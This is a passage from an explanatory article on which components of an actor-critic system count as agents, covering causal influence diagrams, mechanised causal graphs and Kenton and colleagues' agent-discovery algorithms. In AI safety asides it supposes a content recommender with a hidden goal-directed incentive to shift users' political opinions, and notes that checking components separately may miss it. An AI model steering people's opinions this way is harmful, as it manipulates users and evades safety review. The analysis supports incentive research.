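# Which part is the agent? Attributing agency to systems with separate policy and value components

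## What are policy and value components, and why is it unclear which is the agent?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that the designers attach to outcomes. Researchers call the system's rule for choosing actions its policy. Many systems also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward a state or an action will bring. An actor-critic system has separate components for the policy and the value function. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic (or value component) predicts the reward that will follow. The design goes back to the 1970s and is still common.

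People usually say that "the agent" in these systems pursues reward, but it is less clear what "agent" refers to. The actor is a natural candidate because it selects the actions, but only the critic learns directly from the reward. There may also be two agents with different aims, a single agent made up of both the actor and the critic, or, under a strict definition of "agent", none.

### A one-step example

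The question arises even in a problem with a single action. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analyses a one-step actor-critic system, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a full set of equations for it. The example below uses concrete numbers for this system.

The actor picks an action A, which affects a state S. Both A and S are either 0 or 1. S is 1 with probability 0.2 if A is 0, and with probability 0.8 if A is 1. The reward R is 1 if S is 1, and 0 otherwise.

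The critic holds a table Q with one entry for each action, and each entry is a prediction of the reward that the action will bring. In the equations of Jørgensen and colleagues, the accurate entry for action a is

r₀(1 − sₐ) + r₁sₐ

where sₐ is the probability that action a leads to state 1, and r₀ and r₁ are the probabilities of reward in states 0 and 1. Here r₀ = 0 and r₁ = 1, so each entry is just the chance of reaching state 1, and an accurate table reads (0.2, 0.8). The actor compares the two entries and takes the action with the larger one (a tie goes to action 1). With this table it takes action 1.

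The critic learns its table by comparison with what happens. Write Y for the entry that belongs to the action taken, so that Y = Q(A). After each run the critic receives the score W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction matches the reward. It may seem odd that this leads to a prediction of 0.8 when the reward is always 0 or 1. But suppose the critic predicts some number q for action 1. Its average squared error is then

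0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q² = (q − 0.8)² + 0.16

which is smallest at q = 0.8. The remaining 0.16 comes from chance in the environment, and no prediction removes it. The same reasoning gives 0.2 for action 0, provided that the actor tries action 0 often enough during training for the critic to learn about it.

### Why neither component seems to pursue reward

The pair obtains reward in 80% of runs, the best any policy can do in this problem, yet neither component has reward as its own objective.

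The actor's score is Y, the number in the critic's table, and it receives no other information about reward. If we replace the accurate table with a false one containing the values (0.9, 0.1), the actor takes action 0. It then gets a high score, 0.9, even though only 20% of runs now produce reward.

Reward as such does not improve the critic's score. An accurate critic's average squared error is 0.16 whether the actor takes action 1 or action 0, so the critic does equally well with an actor that always makes the worse choice. With an actor that flips a coin, reward comes in half of all runs and the critic's average error is still 0.16. The errors are equal because of the particular numbers 0.2 and 0.8, but with other numbers the critic's score can favor the worse action. If action 0 never led to state 1, for example, the critic could predict its outcome perfectly, and would score best when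 the actor took the action that never earned reward.

Jørgensen and colleagues find it puzzling that the whole system appears to pursue a goal that neither part has. They compare this to the way people talk about groups. People say that a company is following a new strategy, or that one country wants something that another opposes, and such statements often help to predict what happens next even when no single employee or citizen has that aim. Some writers have gone further and described individual human minds as collections of smaller agents. If they are right, there may be no single correct level at which to look for agency. The actor-critic system is convenient for studying the problem because it has only two parts and every number in it is known.

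### Causal graphs and interventions

The literature on this puzzle describes it with causal models. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In the example, the action A affects S, and S affects R. A and the table Q together determine the prediction Y, and Y and R determine the critic's score W.

The graph represents a structural causal model, which has an equation for each variable in terms of its direct causes and some random noise. The equation for Y is Y = Q(A), with no noise. The equation for S uses a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and sets S to 1 if the number is below 0.2 after action 0, or below 0.8 after action 1.

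An intervention is a change to one of these equations from outside the system. A hard intervention replaces the equation with a fixed value. Setting the state to 1, written do(S = 1), removes the arrow from A to S because the state no longer depends on the action. A soft intervention replaces the equation with a different one, in which the variable may still depend on its causes. In both cases, the change spreads only along the arrows, from causes to effects.

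This makes intervening different from observing. Suppose the actor flips a coin to choose its action. Among the runs that end in state 1, 80% began with action 1, so an observer who sees state 1 can infer that the action was probably 1. If we instead force the state to be 1 in every run, only half of the runs will have begun with action 1, because setting the state doesn't affect the earlier action.

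### Decisions, utilities and chance

A plain causal graph has no agents in it. To represent one, a modeller labels some of the variables. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes the labels for reinforcement learning. Squares mark decisions, which are variables the agent sets. Diamonds mark utilities, whose total the agent maximises. Circles mark chance variables, which follow fixed probabilities. In the usual picture of a reinforcement learning problem, actions are squares, rewards are diamonds and states are circles.

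An arrow into a square shows what information is available to the agent when it decides. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard example from economics throughout. A worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer the worker a job. The system has access to the worker's education but not the worker's temperament. The graph therefore has an arrow from education to the hiring decision but none from temperament, even though temperament affects how much the firm gains from the hire.

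A game graph is a causal graph whose variables are labelled as decision, utility or chance. Each decision and utility is assigned to an agent, and when there are several agents, colours show which decisions and utilities belong to the same one. Unlike the other variables, decision variables start without an equation. The agent supplies one by choosing a policy. Once every agent has done so, the game graph becomes an ordinary causal model that can be used to compute each agent's expected utility.

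In the actor-critic system, it is unclear which variables to label as decisions and which as utilities. A modeller could make A a decision with utility Y and Q a decision with utility W, which gives two agents. A modeller could also leave out the critic, make A the only decision and label the reward R as its utility. Both diagrams look reasonable, and the causal arrows among the variables are not enough to choose between them.

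### Single runs and the rules behind them

So far the variables have been object-level variables, which take a value in a single run, such as the action, the state or the reward. Each of them also has a rule that fixes how it depends on its causes. Hammond and colleagues add these rules to the graph as variables too, called mechanism variables. Most later work uses a tilde for them. The mechanism variable for the action A is Ã, which is the policy. The mechanism variable for the state S is S̃, which in the example is the pair of probabilities 0.2 and 0.8.

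| Object-level variable | Its mechanism | Rule in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A, the action | Ã, the actor's policy | take action 1 |
| S, the state | S̃ | state 1 with probability 0.2 after action 0, and 0.8 after action 1 |
| R, the reward | R̃ | 0 in state 0, 1 in state 1 |
| Q, the critic's table | Q̃ | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Y, the predicted reward | Ỹ | the entry of Q for action A |
| W, the critic's score | W̃ | −(R − Y)² |

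Mechanisms can influence one another, and a mechanised causal graph shows these influences together with the object-level variables. The extra layer is needed to show, for example, that the critic's table contains the numbers 0.2 and 0.8 because the environment has those probabilities. Arrows between object-level variables can't express this, because in any single run the table is set before the state occurs, so the state can't have shaped it. The dependence is between the rules, and training creates it.

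The extra layer also lets us distinguish two kinds of intervention that are easy to confuse. Hammond and colleagues call an intervention pre-policy if it happens before the agents choose their policies, so they can take it into account, and post-policy if it happens afterwards, when they can no longer adapt. Kenton and colleagues explain the difference using repeated runs. A change to a mechanism applies in every run, including those in training, and the researcher looks at the outcome once learning has settled. A change to an object-level variable applies in one run after learning has settled, so the system has had no chance to learn about it.

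Suppose the environment's probabilities are swapped, so that action 0 now leads to state 1 with probability 0.8 and action 1 with probability 0.2. If the swap happens after training, the actor still takes action 1, and reward arrives in 20% of runs. The critic's table stays at (0.2, 0.8), and its average squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.52. If the swap is in place from the start of training, the critic learns the table (0.8, 0.2), the actor takes action 0, and reward arrives in 80% of runs, as before. The physical change is the same in both cases, but only the second is a mechanism intervention, meaning a change to a rule that the system can learn about and adapt to.

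A change can also be visible to some parts of a system but not others. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, point out that earlier work made each intervention visible either to every agent or to none, and they extend the theory to interventions that only some of the agents can take into account. Suppose that, in an actor-critic system, the critic keeps learning after the probabilities trade places but the actor is frozen. The critic's table becomes (0.8, 0.2), the actor keeps taking action 1, and the critic correctly predicts a reward of 0.2. The critic's error returns to its minimum of 0.16, but the pair still earns reward in only 20% of runs. So anyone who asks how "the system" responds to a change must say which of its parts could learn about the change.

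### Best response and Nash equilibrium

When one component's best choice depends on another's, as the actor's does on the critic's, researchers use two concepts from game theory. A best response is a policy that maximises an agent's expected utility while all other mechanisms stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the others.

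Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate both with the battle of the sexes, a textbook game in which two people each choose between opera and football. They would rather be together than apart, but the first prefers opera and the second prefers football.

| | Second chooses opera | Second chooses football |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses opera** | 2 for the first, 1 for the second | 0 for both |
| **First chooses football** | 0 for both | 1 for the first, 2 for the second |

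If the second person goes to the opera, the first person's best response is to go too, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0. The second person likewise does best by joining the first, so both going to the opera is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to the football. In a third equilibrium, the first person chooses opera with probability 2/3 and the second chooses it with probability 1/3. The first person then expects 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from opera and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 from football, and so has no reason to change. The same is true of the second person. Each expects 2/3, which is less than either would get by giving in to the other. In an equilibrium, no one can gain by changing their strategy alone, but the outcome can still be bad for everyone.

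This is relevant to the actor-critic system if we treat its two components as players. The accurate table (0.2, 0.8) and the policy of taking action 1 are best responses to each other, but so are the inaccurate table (0.2, 0.1) and the policy of taking action 0. In the second pair, the actor cannot raise its score by switching actions, because action 0 has the larger entry. The false entry of 0.1 doesn't lower the critic's score, because the actor never takes action 1. The system therefore keeps getting reward in only 20% of runs, since neither component can improve its own score alone.

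Practical systems avoid this trap by making the actor occasionally try each action during training, which exposes the false entry. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude it from their model by writing the critic's equation so that both entries are always accurate. S̃ and R̃ then determine the critic's table, and the table determines the policy, with no dependence in the other direction. The only solution is the table (0.2, 0.8) with action 1. The claim that the pair reliably obtains reward therefore depends on the critic being accurate about actions the actor does not normally take, and so does the rest of the analysis.

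### Why the choice of agent matters

Much of the interest in these diagrams comes from AI safety research. Everitt and colleagues use them to compare proposed designs for advanced AI systems before implementation details are settled, working out from the graph what each system would have reason to influence. This kind of analysis takes the squares and diamonds as given, so if they are in the wrong places, the conclusions about incentives will be wrong too.

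The actor-critic system shows how easy it is to misidentify the agent. Kenton and colleagues discuss a plausible-looking diagram in which the critic is the only agent. On the standard reading of that diagram, the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, but in practice it steers towards state 1 whenever it can. The mistake is harmless when the state is just 0 or 1. It would be more harmful in a system that recommends online content, where the state might be a user's political opinions and a safety review needs to determine whether the system has an incentive to shift them.

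Jørgensen and colleagues are concerned with a larger version of the same problem, in which several simple AI systems together form an agent with goals and capabilities that none of them has alone. Checking each system separately could miss such an agent. Similarly, checking the actor and the critic separately finds no component whose objective is reward.

Modellers have often used their own judgement, with little argument, to decide which variables count as decisions. Kenton and colleagues proposed using experiments instead, starting from the idea that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects.

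## What makes something an agent on the causal definition, and how is it tested?

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. They explain this by comparing a firm with a rock. The firm sets the price of its product to maximise profit. Suppose it has no costs and sells 100 − 10p units at price p. Its profit is p(100 − 10p), which is highest at a price of 5. If consumers become twice as sensitive to price, it sells 100 − 20p units and the best price falls to 2.50. A firm that learns about the change will probably charge less. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but if someone widens the pipe, the rock stays the same size. So the firm is an agent and the rock isn't, though watching them in their usual surroundings wouldn't show the difference, because the price and the size of the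 rock are both optimal there.

The firm has to find out about the change before it can respond. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adopts the definition, makes this condition explicit. An agent would adapt if it "were aware" that its decisions had different effects. This awareness doesn't require consciousness, and for an animal or a learning program, repeated trials under the new conditions are enough. The paper also requires an agent to have some representation of how actions lead to outcomes. Kenton and colleagues' test doesn't require this, because it depends only on whether the policy changes, not on what happens inside the system. Whether a system counts as an agent can therefore depend on whether the process that designed or trained it is considered part of it.

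Older accounts of agency overlap with this one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts a system as an agent if it is useful to understand its behaviour as trying to achieve an objective. Kenton and colleagues keep his idea that reasons move an agent's behaviour, but replace the judgement about usefulness with an experiment. Writers on cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback, described agents as systems whose behaviour adapts to achieve an objective. That is close to the causal definition if "adapts" covers changes of policy as well as changes of action. Alex Flint (2020) defined an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target states. His definition doesn't specify which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment, which is the question in dispute for an actor and a critic. Scott Garrabrant (2021)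 described agents as ways for the future to influence the past, through the agent's model of the future. The graphs that follow contain arrows that point backward in the same way. Other definitions are based on how far an objective compresses a description of behaviour, but these depend only on what a system actually does, so they can misclassify the rock as an agent.

### The mouse and the cheese

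*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) introduces its method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse's decision, D, is whether to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. X is the side where it ends up. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

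A mouse that goes right can get the cheese in two ways. It can reach the right side and find the cheese there, or slip to the left when the cheese happens to be on the left. The total probability is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse goes left, the probability is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the best policy is to go right. If we set q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, the two probabilities swap and the best policy is to go left. Making the floor so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side (p = 0.25) has the same effect. If we make both changes, the best policy is again to go right.

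| p | q | Chance of cheese if the mouse goes right | Chance if it goes left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |

In general, going right rather than left improves the mouse's chances by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The sign of this product changes only when p or q crosses one half. An experimenter who moved q from 0.9 to 0.6 would see no change in policy, even from a perfectly rational mouse, because going right would still be better by 0.1. The test can therefore miss an agent if the experimenter tries only mild changes.

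The changes to p and q are mechanism interventions. In the graph, the rule for the cheese, Ũ, has an arrow to the mouse's policy, D̃. Like the dependence of the critic's table on the environment, this arrow comes from learning, so it can go against the order of events in a single run. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and receives a reward. The rule for rewards affects the reward in round 1, which affects the program's policy in round 2. If we leave the events of round 1 out of the graph, the reward rule has a direct arrow to the later policy. We then treat the rules in the two rounds as a single rule, because a mechanism intervention changes both together.

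### Finding the arrows

The method consists of three algorithms. Algorithm 1 uses experimental results to draw a mechanised causal graph. Algorithm 2 converts this graph into a game graph, with decisions, utilities and agents. Algorithm 3 converts a game graph back into a mechanised causal graph.

Algorithm 1 begins with leave-one-out causal discovery. To test whether a variable W directly affects a variable V, the experimenter holds every other variable fixed, changes W, and checks whether the distribution of V changes. Because the other variables are fixed, W cannot affect V through them. The algorithm draws an arrow from W to V if the distribution changes for at least one choice of the fixed values and one pair of values of W. The experimenter repeats this test for every ordered pair of variables, including the mechanisms. The procedure also works when the arrows form a loop, as they often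 do between the policies of agents who respond to one another.

In the mouse example, the experimenter can hold p at 0.75 and lower q from 0.9 to 0.1. The policy changes from right to left, so there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃. Lowering p from 0.75 to 0.25 while holding q at 0.9 also changes the policy, so there is an arrow from the ice rule X̃ to D̃. To test the opposite direction, the experimenter forces the mouse to go left in every run. This doesn't change the ice or the usual place of the cheese, so there are no arrows from D̃ to X̃ or Ũ.

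Causal modellers usually assume that there are no arrows between mechanisms, which is called the principle of independent causal mechanisms. For example, altitude affects air temperature through a physical law, and the law is the same in a country with more mountains. Kenton and colleagues point out that an agent's policy violates this principle, because the policy depends on the rules that govern its consequences. Agents therefore show up in the data as exceptions to an assumption that much of causal machine learning relies on.

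### Separating goals from means

The mouse's policy responds to the ice as well as to the cheese, but only the cheese is its goal. To tell which one is the goal, the method uses what Kenton and colleagues call a structural mechanism intervention, a mechanism intervention after which a variable no longer depends on its causes in the graph. For instance, an experimenter could give the mouse cheese in a random half of runs, regardless of where the mouse ends up.

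An edge (an arrow in the graph) from W̃ to Ṽ is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

1. Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W no longer affects any other object-level variable.
2. Ṽ stops responding to W̃ when V no longer affects any other object-level variable.

The edge from the ice rule to the policy fails condition 1. The mouse's position matters to it only because it affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, and handing out cheese at random removes that effect. The chance of cheese is then 0.5 for both choices, however slippery the floor is, so the mouse has no reason to change its policy when p changes.

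The edge from the cheese rule to the policy meets both conditions. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so there are no effects to cut off, and the response to q that the experimenter has already seen satisfies condition 1. To test condition 2, the experimenter can let the mouse choose but then carry it to a random side. The mouse's choice then no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, so it has no reason to choose differently when q changes. The edge is therefore terminal, and the mouse pursues the cheese for its own sake.

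Condition 2 excludes things that respond to their surroundings but don't do so to bring about an outcome. Suppose a compass needle replaces the mouse and the cheese comes in a magnetic tin. If the tin is usually on the left instead of the right, the needle will usually point left. But it will do so just as reliably when its direction has no effect on anything. The edge is therefore not terminal, and the needle isn't an agent.

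### From terminal edges to agents

For each terminal edge from W̃ to Ṽ, Algorithm 2 labels V a decision and W a utility. Variables that never receive a label are chance variables. The algorithm assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects their mechanisms, regardless of which way the edges point.

The mouse's graph has one terminal edge, from Ũ to D̃, so Algorithm 2 labels D a decision and U a utility, and assigns both to one agent. X is a chance variable. If a system has no terminal edges, the algorithm finds no agents and returns an ordinary causal graph.

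One agent can make several decisions. Kenton and colleagues adapt an example from Langlois and Everitt in which a system acts twice and a human may override either action. Both policies have a terminal edge from the rule for the same utility, so Algorithm 2 assigns both decisions to one agent. Algorithm 1 also finds a non-terminal edge from the rule for overriding the first action to the policy for that action. This edge shows that the policy takes a possible override into account, which helps in judging how easily people could redirect the system.

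### From a game graph back to the mechanisms

Algorithm 3 takes a game graph and determines which rules each policy would respond to, using Koller and Milch's s-reachability criterion. To test whether a variable V is s-reachable from a decision D, we add an extra cause of V to the graph, written V̂, which represents a change in the rule for V. Let U^D be the agent's utilities that D can affect. V is s-reachable from D if V̂ is d-connected to U^D given D and the variables the agent observes when it makes the decision.

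D-connection is a way of reading from a graph whether one variable can still carry information about another when we already know the values of certain others. As Mishra and colleagues define it, two variables are d-connected if there is at least one path between them that the known variables don't block. There are three cases:

- In a chain A → B → C, knowing B blocks the path.
- In a fork A ← B → C, knowing B blocks the path.
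- In a collider A → B ← C, the path is blocked unless we know B or something downstream of B.

In the mouse example, the extra cause of X gives the path X̂ → X → U. The mouse doesn't know X when it decides, so the path is open and Algorithm 3 draws an edge from X̃ to D̃. The extra cause of U is connected to U directly, so the algorithm also draws an edge from Ũ to D̃. It marks an edge as terminal if the edge comes from the rule for one of the agent's utilities and the decision affects that utility by a path that doesn't go through another of the agent's utilities. The path D → X → U meets this condition, so the edge from Ũ is terminal, as in the experiments.

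Some rules do not matter to a policy, such as the rule for a lamp that the mouse sees before moving. Suppose the lamp is either on or off in each run, and the usual place of the cheese depends on it. To choose well, the mouse needs to know where the cheese tends to be when the lamp is on and when it is off, but not how often the lamp is on. Because the mouse observes the lamp, the lamp blocks the path in the graph from its extra cause to U, so Algorithm 3 draws no edge from the lamp's rule to the policy. If we cover the lamp, the path opens. The mouse must then go by how often the cheese is on each side overall, which depends on how often the lamp is on.

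Kenton and colleagues prove, under assumptions shared with the correctness theorem, that running Algorithm 3 on a game graph and then Algorithm 2 on the result gives back the original game graph. A round trip that starts from a mechanised causal graph can fail, because that graph may contain edges that a game graph cannot represent. For it to work, any mechanism with an incoming edge must also have an incoming terminal edge.

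Kenton and colleagues use a system that recommends online content to show how a game graph can mislead. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggested rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. According to the game graph, the system then has no incentive to shift the user's opinions. But in practice, engineers usually train a click predictor on past user data. If people reacted to content differently, the data would change, which would change the predictor and therefore the policy the system learns. There is therefore a path from the rule for how opinions change to the rule for predicted clicks, and from there to the policy. On the causal definition, this is evidence that the system influences opinions in a goal-directed way. The game graph is the same whether or not this path exists. Kenton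 and colleagues conclude that game graphs reliably show incentives only when the mechanisms of non-decision variables have no incoming edges.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

The main theoretical result is that Algorithms 1 and 2 together recover the true game graph of a system that satisfies five assumptions. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which reprints the summary of the 2023 journal version, states that the method detects agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The 2022 abstract does not include this qualification.

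To state the assumption about separate agents, we link each of an agent's decisions to every one of that agent's utilities it affects, ignoring effects that pass through another of those utilities.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Separate agents | Each connected group of links contains all the decisions and utilities of exactly one agent, with at least one of each. |
| Best responses | Whatever mechanism interventions the experimenter makes, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation where it has to decide. |
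| Consistent tie-breaking | Each agent has a fixed order of preference among policies that are equally good, so it never switches without a reason. |
| Only decisions adapt | Only the mechanisms of decision variables have incoming terminal edges. |
| Free choice of rules | The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way. |

The proof begins with the arrows between object-level variables. In a game graph, an arrow into a decision means that the agent can observe a variable, but the agent may ignore what it sees. Because the experimenter can choose the rules freely, they can solve this problem by imposing a policy that uses every observation, so that each one visibly affects the action.

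The next step is to show that the algorithms find every decision. Take a decision D with values 0 and 1. By the assumption of separate agents, there is a path from D to one of the agent's utilities, U, that doesn't pass through any of that agent's other utilities. The experimenter can choose the rules freely, so they make each variable on this path copy the one before it and make all other variables ignore D. U is then 1 when D is 1 and 0 when D is 0. Because agents give best responses, the agent chooses D = 1. The experimenter then inverts the rule for U, so that only D = 0 earns a utility of 1, and cuts U off from anything it affects. The agent switches to D = 0, so the edge from Ũ to D̃ satisfies condition 1. If the experimenter instead cuts D off from everything it affects, all policies are equally good, and consistent tie-breaking keeps the agent from switching, which satisfies condition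 2. Algorithm 2 therefore labels D a decision. The same construction works for any utility, so the algorithm also finds every utility.

The algorithms must also avoid labelling variables as decisions or utilities when they aren't. False decisions are impossible under the assumption that only decisions adapt. To rule out false utilities, suppose that W is not a utility but there is a terminal edge from W̃ to some Ṽ. V must then be a decision. Because the agent gives best responses and breaks ties consistently, it changes its policy only if the change to W̃ affects the expected utility of its options. All other mechanisms are fixed, so any such effect has to go through W. But W isn't a utility, and the experimenter has cut it off from everything it affects, so the edge can't exist. The terminal edges are exactly the links between decisions and utilities with their direction reversed, so the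 assumption of separate agents ensures that each connected group corresponds to one agent.

The theorem shows that the algorithms correctly distinguish agents from the rest of a system, assuming that the agents maximise expected utility and that nothing else adapts for the sake of its effects. It doesn't show that anything that passes the test must be maximising expected utility, and a trained neural network may well respond to some changes and not to others. Kenton and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee under weaker assumptions. Algorithm 2 will find a decision, though it may also mislabel other variables, if three conditions hold. The graph must include either a utility that the decision affects or a variable on the path between them. This variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make changes that alter the best policy and that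 the agent can respond to.

The assumption of best responses can also be relaxed, but this makes the test less sensitive. Hammond and colleagues describe behaviour with rationality relations, which list the policies that an agent might adopt in each set of circumstances. A relation can include every policy whose expected utility is within some margin of the best. For example, a mouse might not switch for a gain of 0.1 or less. If q falls to 0.45, going left is better by only 0.05, so the mouse may keep going right. If q falls to 0.1, the gain is 0.4 and the mouse has to switch. For such an agent, a failure to respond is informative only when the change was large.

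Jørgensen and colleagues later put the rationality relation into the definition itself. A mechanism variable counts as an agent, relative to a given rationality relation and a given utility function, if it always responds in a way that the relation permits. They note that everything is then an agent if the utility is constant, because every policy maximises a constant. The rock then qualifies along with the firm. They call an agent non-trivial if its behaviour also differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which excludes the rock. The compass needle still qualifies, because it changes direction when the tin moves and, like anything else, maximises a constant utility. Excluding it takes something like the requirement that the response stop when the action has no effects.

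### Two cases where the procedure fails

Kenton and colleagues consider most of their assumptions fairly harmless, but they give two examples that violate the assumption of separate agents. In both, they believe that Algorithm 1 produces the correct mechanised causal graph but Algorithm 2 interprets it incorrectly.

One example is the assistance game, which models a robot helping a human without knowing exactly what the human wants. The human and the robot each make two decisions. The human knows their own preferences, but the robot can observe only the human's actions, not those preferences. Both have the same utility, which depends on all four decisions. Terminal edges run from the rule for this utility to all four policies, so Algorithm 2 assigns all the decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues count this as an error, since the human and the robot are two agents who happen to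 want the same thing.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might repair the algorithm, but they leave the idea for future work. An agent meets this condition if the influences among its own policies don't form a loop. Suppose a human wants either tea or coffee and presses a left or right button, and a robot sees which one and fetches a drink. Which button the human should press for tea depends on how the robot interprets the buttons, and how the robot should interpret them depends on which one the human presses for tea. The two policies influence each other in a loop, which might be a reason to assign them to separate agents.

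Part of the difficulty comes from treating utilities as variables in the graph. Jørgensen and colleagues raise a related problem with two agents, one of whom wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and the other as few as possible. If each agent has its own utility variable, the two variables are related logically rather than causally, and an experimenter can't change one independently of the other. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a utility as a function of ordinary variables, such as the number of bicycles, instead of adding it to the graph. This makes it easy to represent two agents who care about the same thing. But their definition of an agent applies to one mechanism variable at a time, so it isn't enough on its own to establish that two of the four decisions in the assistance game belong to the human and two to the robot.

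In the other example, an agent's decision affects another agent's utility but not its own. A manufacturer can make good or bad products at the same cost, and a customer must decide whether to buy before seeing the quality. The customer's decision affects the manufacturer's income, but the product's quality affects only the customer's satisfaction, not whether this sale goes ahead. If the customer's policy is fixed, the manufacturer earns the same whichever quality it chooses, so it has no reason to adapt. Algorithm 2 therefore labels the product's quality and the manufacturer's income as chance variables, and does not identify the manufacturer as an agent.

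Many real manufacturers would behave differently. Customers learn what a company's products are usually like, so its policy on quality affects how many people buy from it, even though the quality of one product doesn't affect the sale of that product. The assumptions of best responses and consistent tie-breaking rule out this kind of strategy, because a best response takes the other agents' policies as fixed. Kenton and colleagues ask which learning systems would discover such a strategy anyway. Jørgensen and colleagues define a form of rationality that would allow it, called first-mover rationality, in which an agent chooses its policy assuming that the others will adapt to it. Whether the manufacturer counts as an agent can therefore depend on which form of rationality the researcher assumes.

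### The cost of running the test

The procedure requires only eight rounds of learning for the mouse. To find out what affects the mouse's policy, the experimenter lets it learn under each of the four combinations of p and q in the table. Testing for terminal edges takes the other four rounds. In two of these, the experimenter hands out cheese at random, with one round for each setting of the ice. In the other two, the experimenter carries the mouse to a random side, with one round for each setting of the cheese. Testing what the policy itself affects requires no learning, because the experimenter imposes the policy.

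The number of rounds grows quickly in larger systems because leave-one-out discovery compares every pair of variables and, for each pair, goes through every combination of values of the other variables. If each mechanism has two possible settings, a system with six mechanisms has 2⁵ = 32 combinations for every policy that the experimenter tests, and a system with 21 mechanisms has 2²⁰, or about a million. When the policy comes from training a neural network, each combination can mean training the network again from scratch. In a discussion below an online summary by Kenton and colleagues, Zachary Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, which matches the number of pairs but does not account for these combinations.

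Even a single combination may take several training runs. Two runs on the same task can end in different policies because of random differences in the starting weights or data order. Assuming consistent tie-breaking removes this problem in theory, but in practice the experimenter has to repeat the training to tell a real response from chance. Kenton and colleagues note that measuring a mechanism exactly would take infinitely many runs.

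These difficulties mainly affect negative results. To show that a policy responds to some rule, an experimenter has to find two settings that differ only in that rule and reliably lead to different policies. Checking whether the edge is terminal takes a few more settings. To show that a policy doesn't respond, the experimenter has to try every combination or argue that the untested ones don't matter. Safety reviewers will often want this harder result, to establish that a system is *not* pursuing influence over something.

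To reduce the work, Kenton and colleagues point to more efficient discovery algorithms, which need fewer experiments but make extra assumptions about the graph. Kenton also suggested merging variables to make the graph smaller. He expected that this would usually not change whether the graph contains an agent, though it can change how many it contains. Some systems don't need retraining because they can learn about a change from a description. Humans are the clearest case, since an experimenter can tell them that their actions now have different consequences.

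A more basic difficulty is deciding which variables are mechanisms. Ryan Carey, who has worked on causal models of incentives, objected in the discussion below Kenton and colleagues' summary that the physical world doesn't come divided into policies and actions. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that there is an objectively right answer. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, replied that repetition, as in the bandit problem, provides a natural division between object-level variables, which vary from round to round, and mechanisms, which are the rules behind them.

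In a critique of the work by Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov argued that this isn't a valid way to discover agents from data. In his view, a mechanism that nobody can change independently, and that we know only from the behaviour it produces, is a product of the modeller's imagination. He added that people can change their policy after a single event, which blurs the line between a run and the rule behind it. His objection is a serious problem for a variable such as a person's political preferences, which no experimenter can set at will. It is less of a problem in machine learning, where engineers can change the reward or the simulated environment by editing a program.

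Everitt conceded in reply that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. He values the test mainly because someone could run it in principle, which forces people to state what they mean when they call something an agent. Researchers who know a system's equations can also use the test without any retraining, because they can calculate how each policy would respond to a change. They can do this for the one-step actor-critic system because all six of its mechanisms are known, and each component's best response can be worked out in a few lines of arithmetic.

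## Does the test find one agent or two in an actor-critic system?

The test finds two agents. The actor's utility is the prediction Y = Q(A), and the critic's is its score W = −(R − Y)². The reward R is not a utility of either. Kenton and colleagues discuss only a few of the influences between mechanisms, but the s-reachability criterion gives the full set.

The causal graph contains the path A → S → R → W and the arrows A → Y, Q → Y and Y → W. It has no arrow from Q to A because the actor's dependence on the table comes from training. This dependence therefore appears as an influence of the critic's rule Q̃ on the actor's policy Ã.

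### What the actor responds to

To find out which rules the actor's policy responds to, we give each variable an extra cause and check whether that cause is d-connected to Y given A. The extra cause of Q is d-connected to Y through the open path Q̂ → Q → Y, and the extra cause of Y is connected to Y directly. So Ã has incoming edges from Q̃ and Ỹ.

Two paths connect Ŝ, the extra cause of S, to Y. A collider that the actor doesn't observe blocks each one: W in Ŝ → S → R → W ← Y, and S in Ŝ → S ← A → Y. Unobserved colliders also block the similar paths from the extra causes of R and W, so there are no edges from S̃, R̃ or W̃ to Ã.

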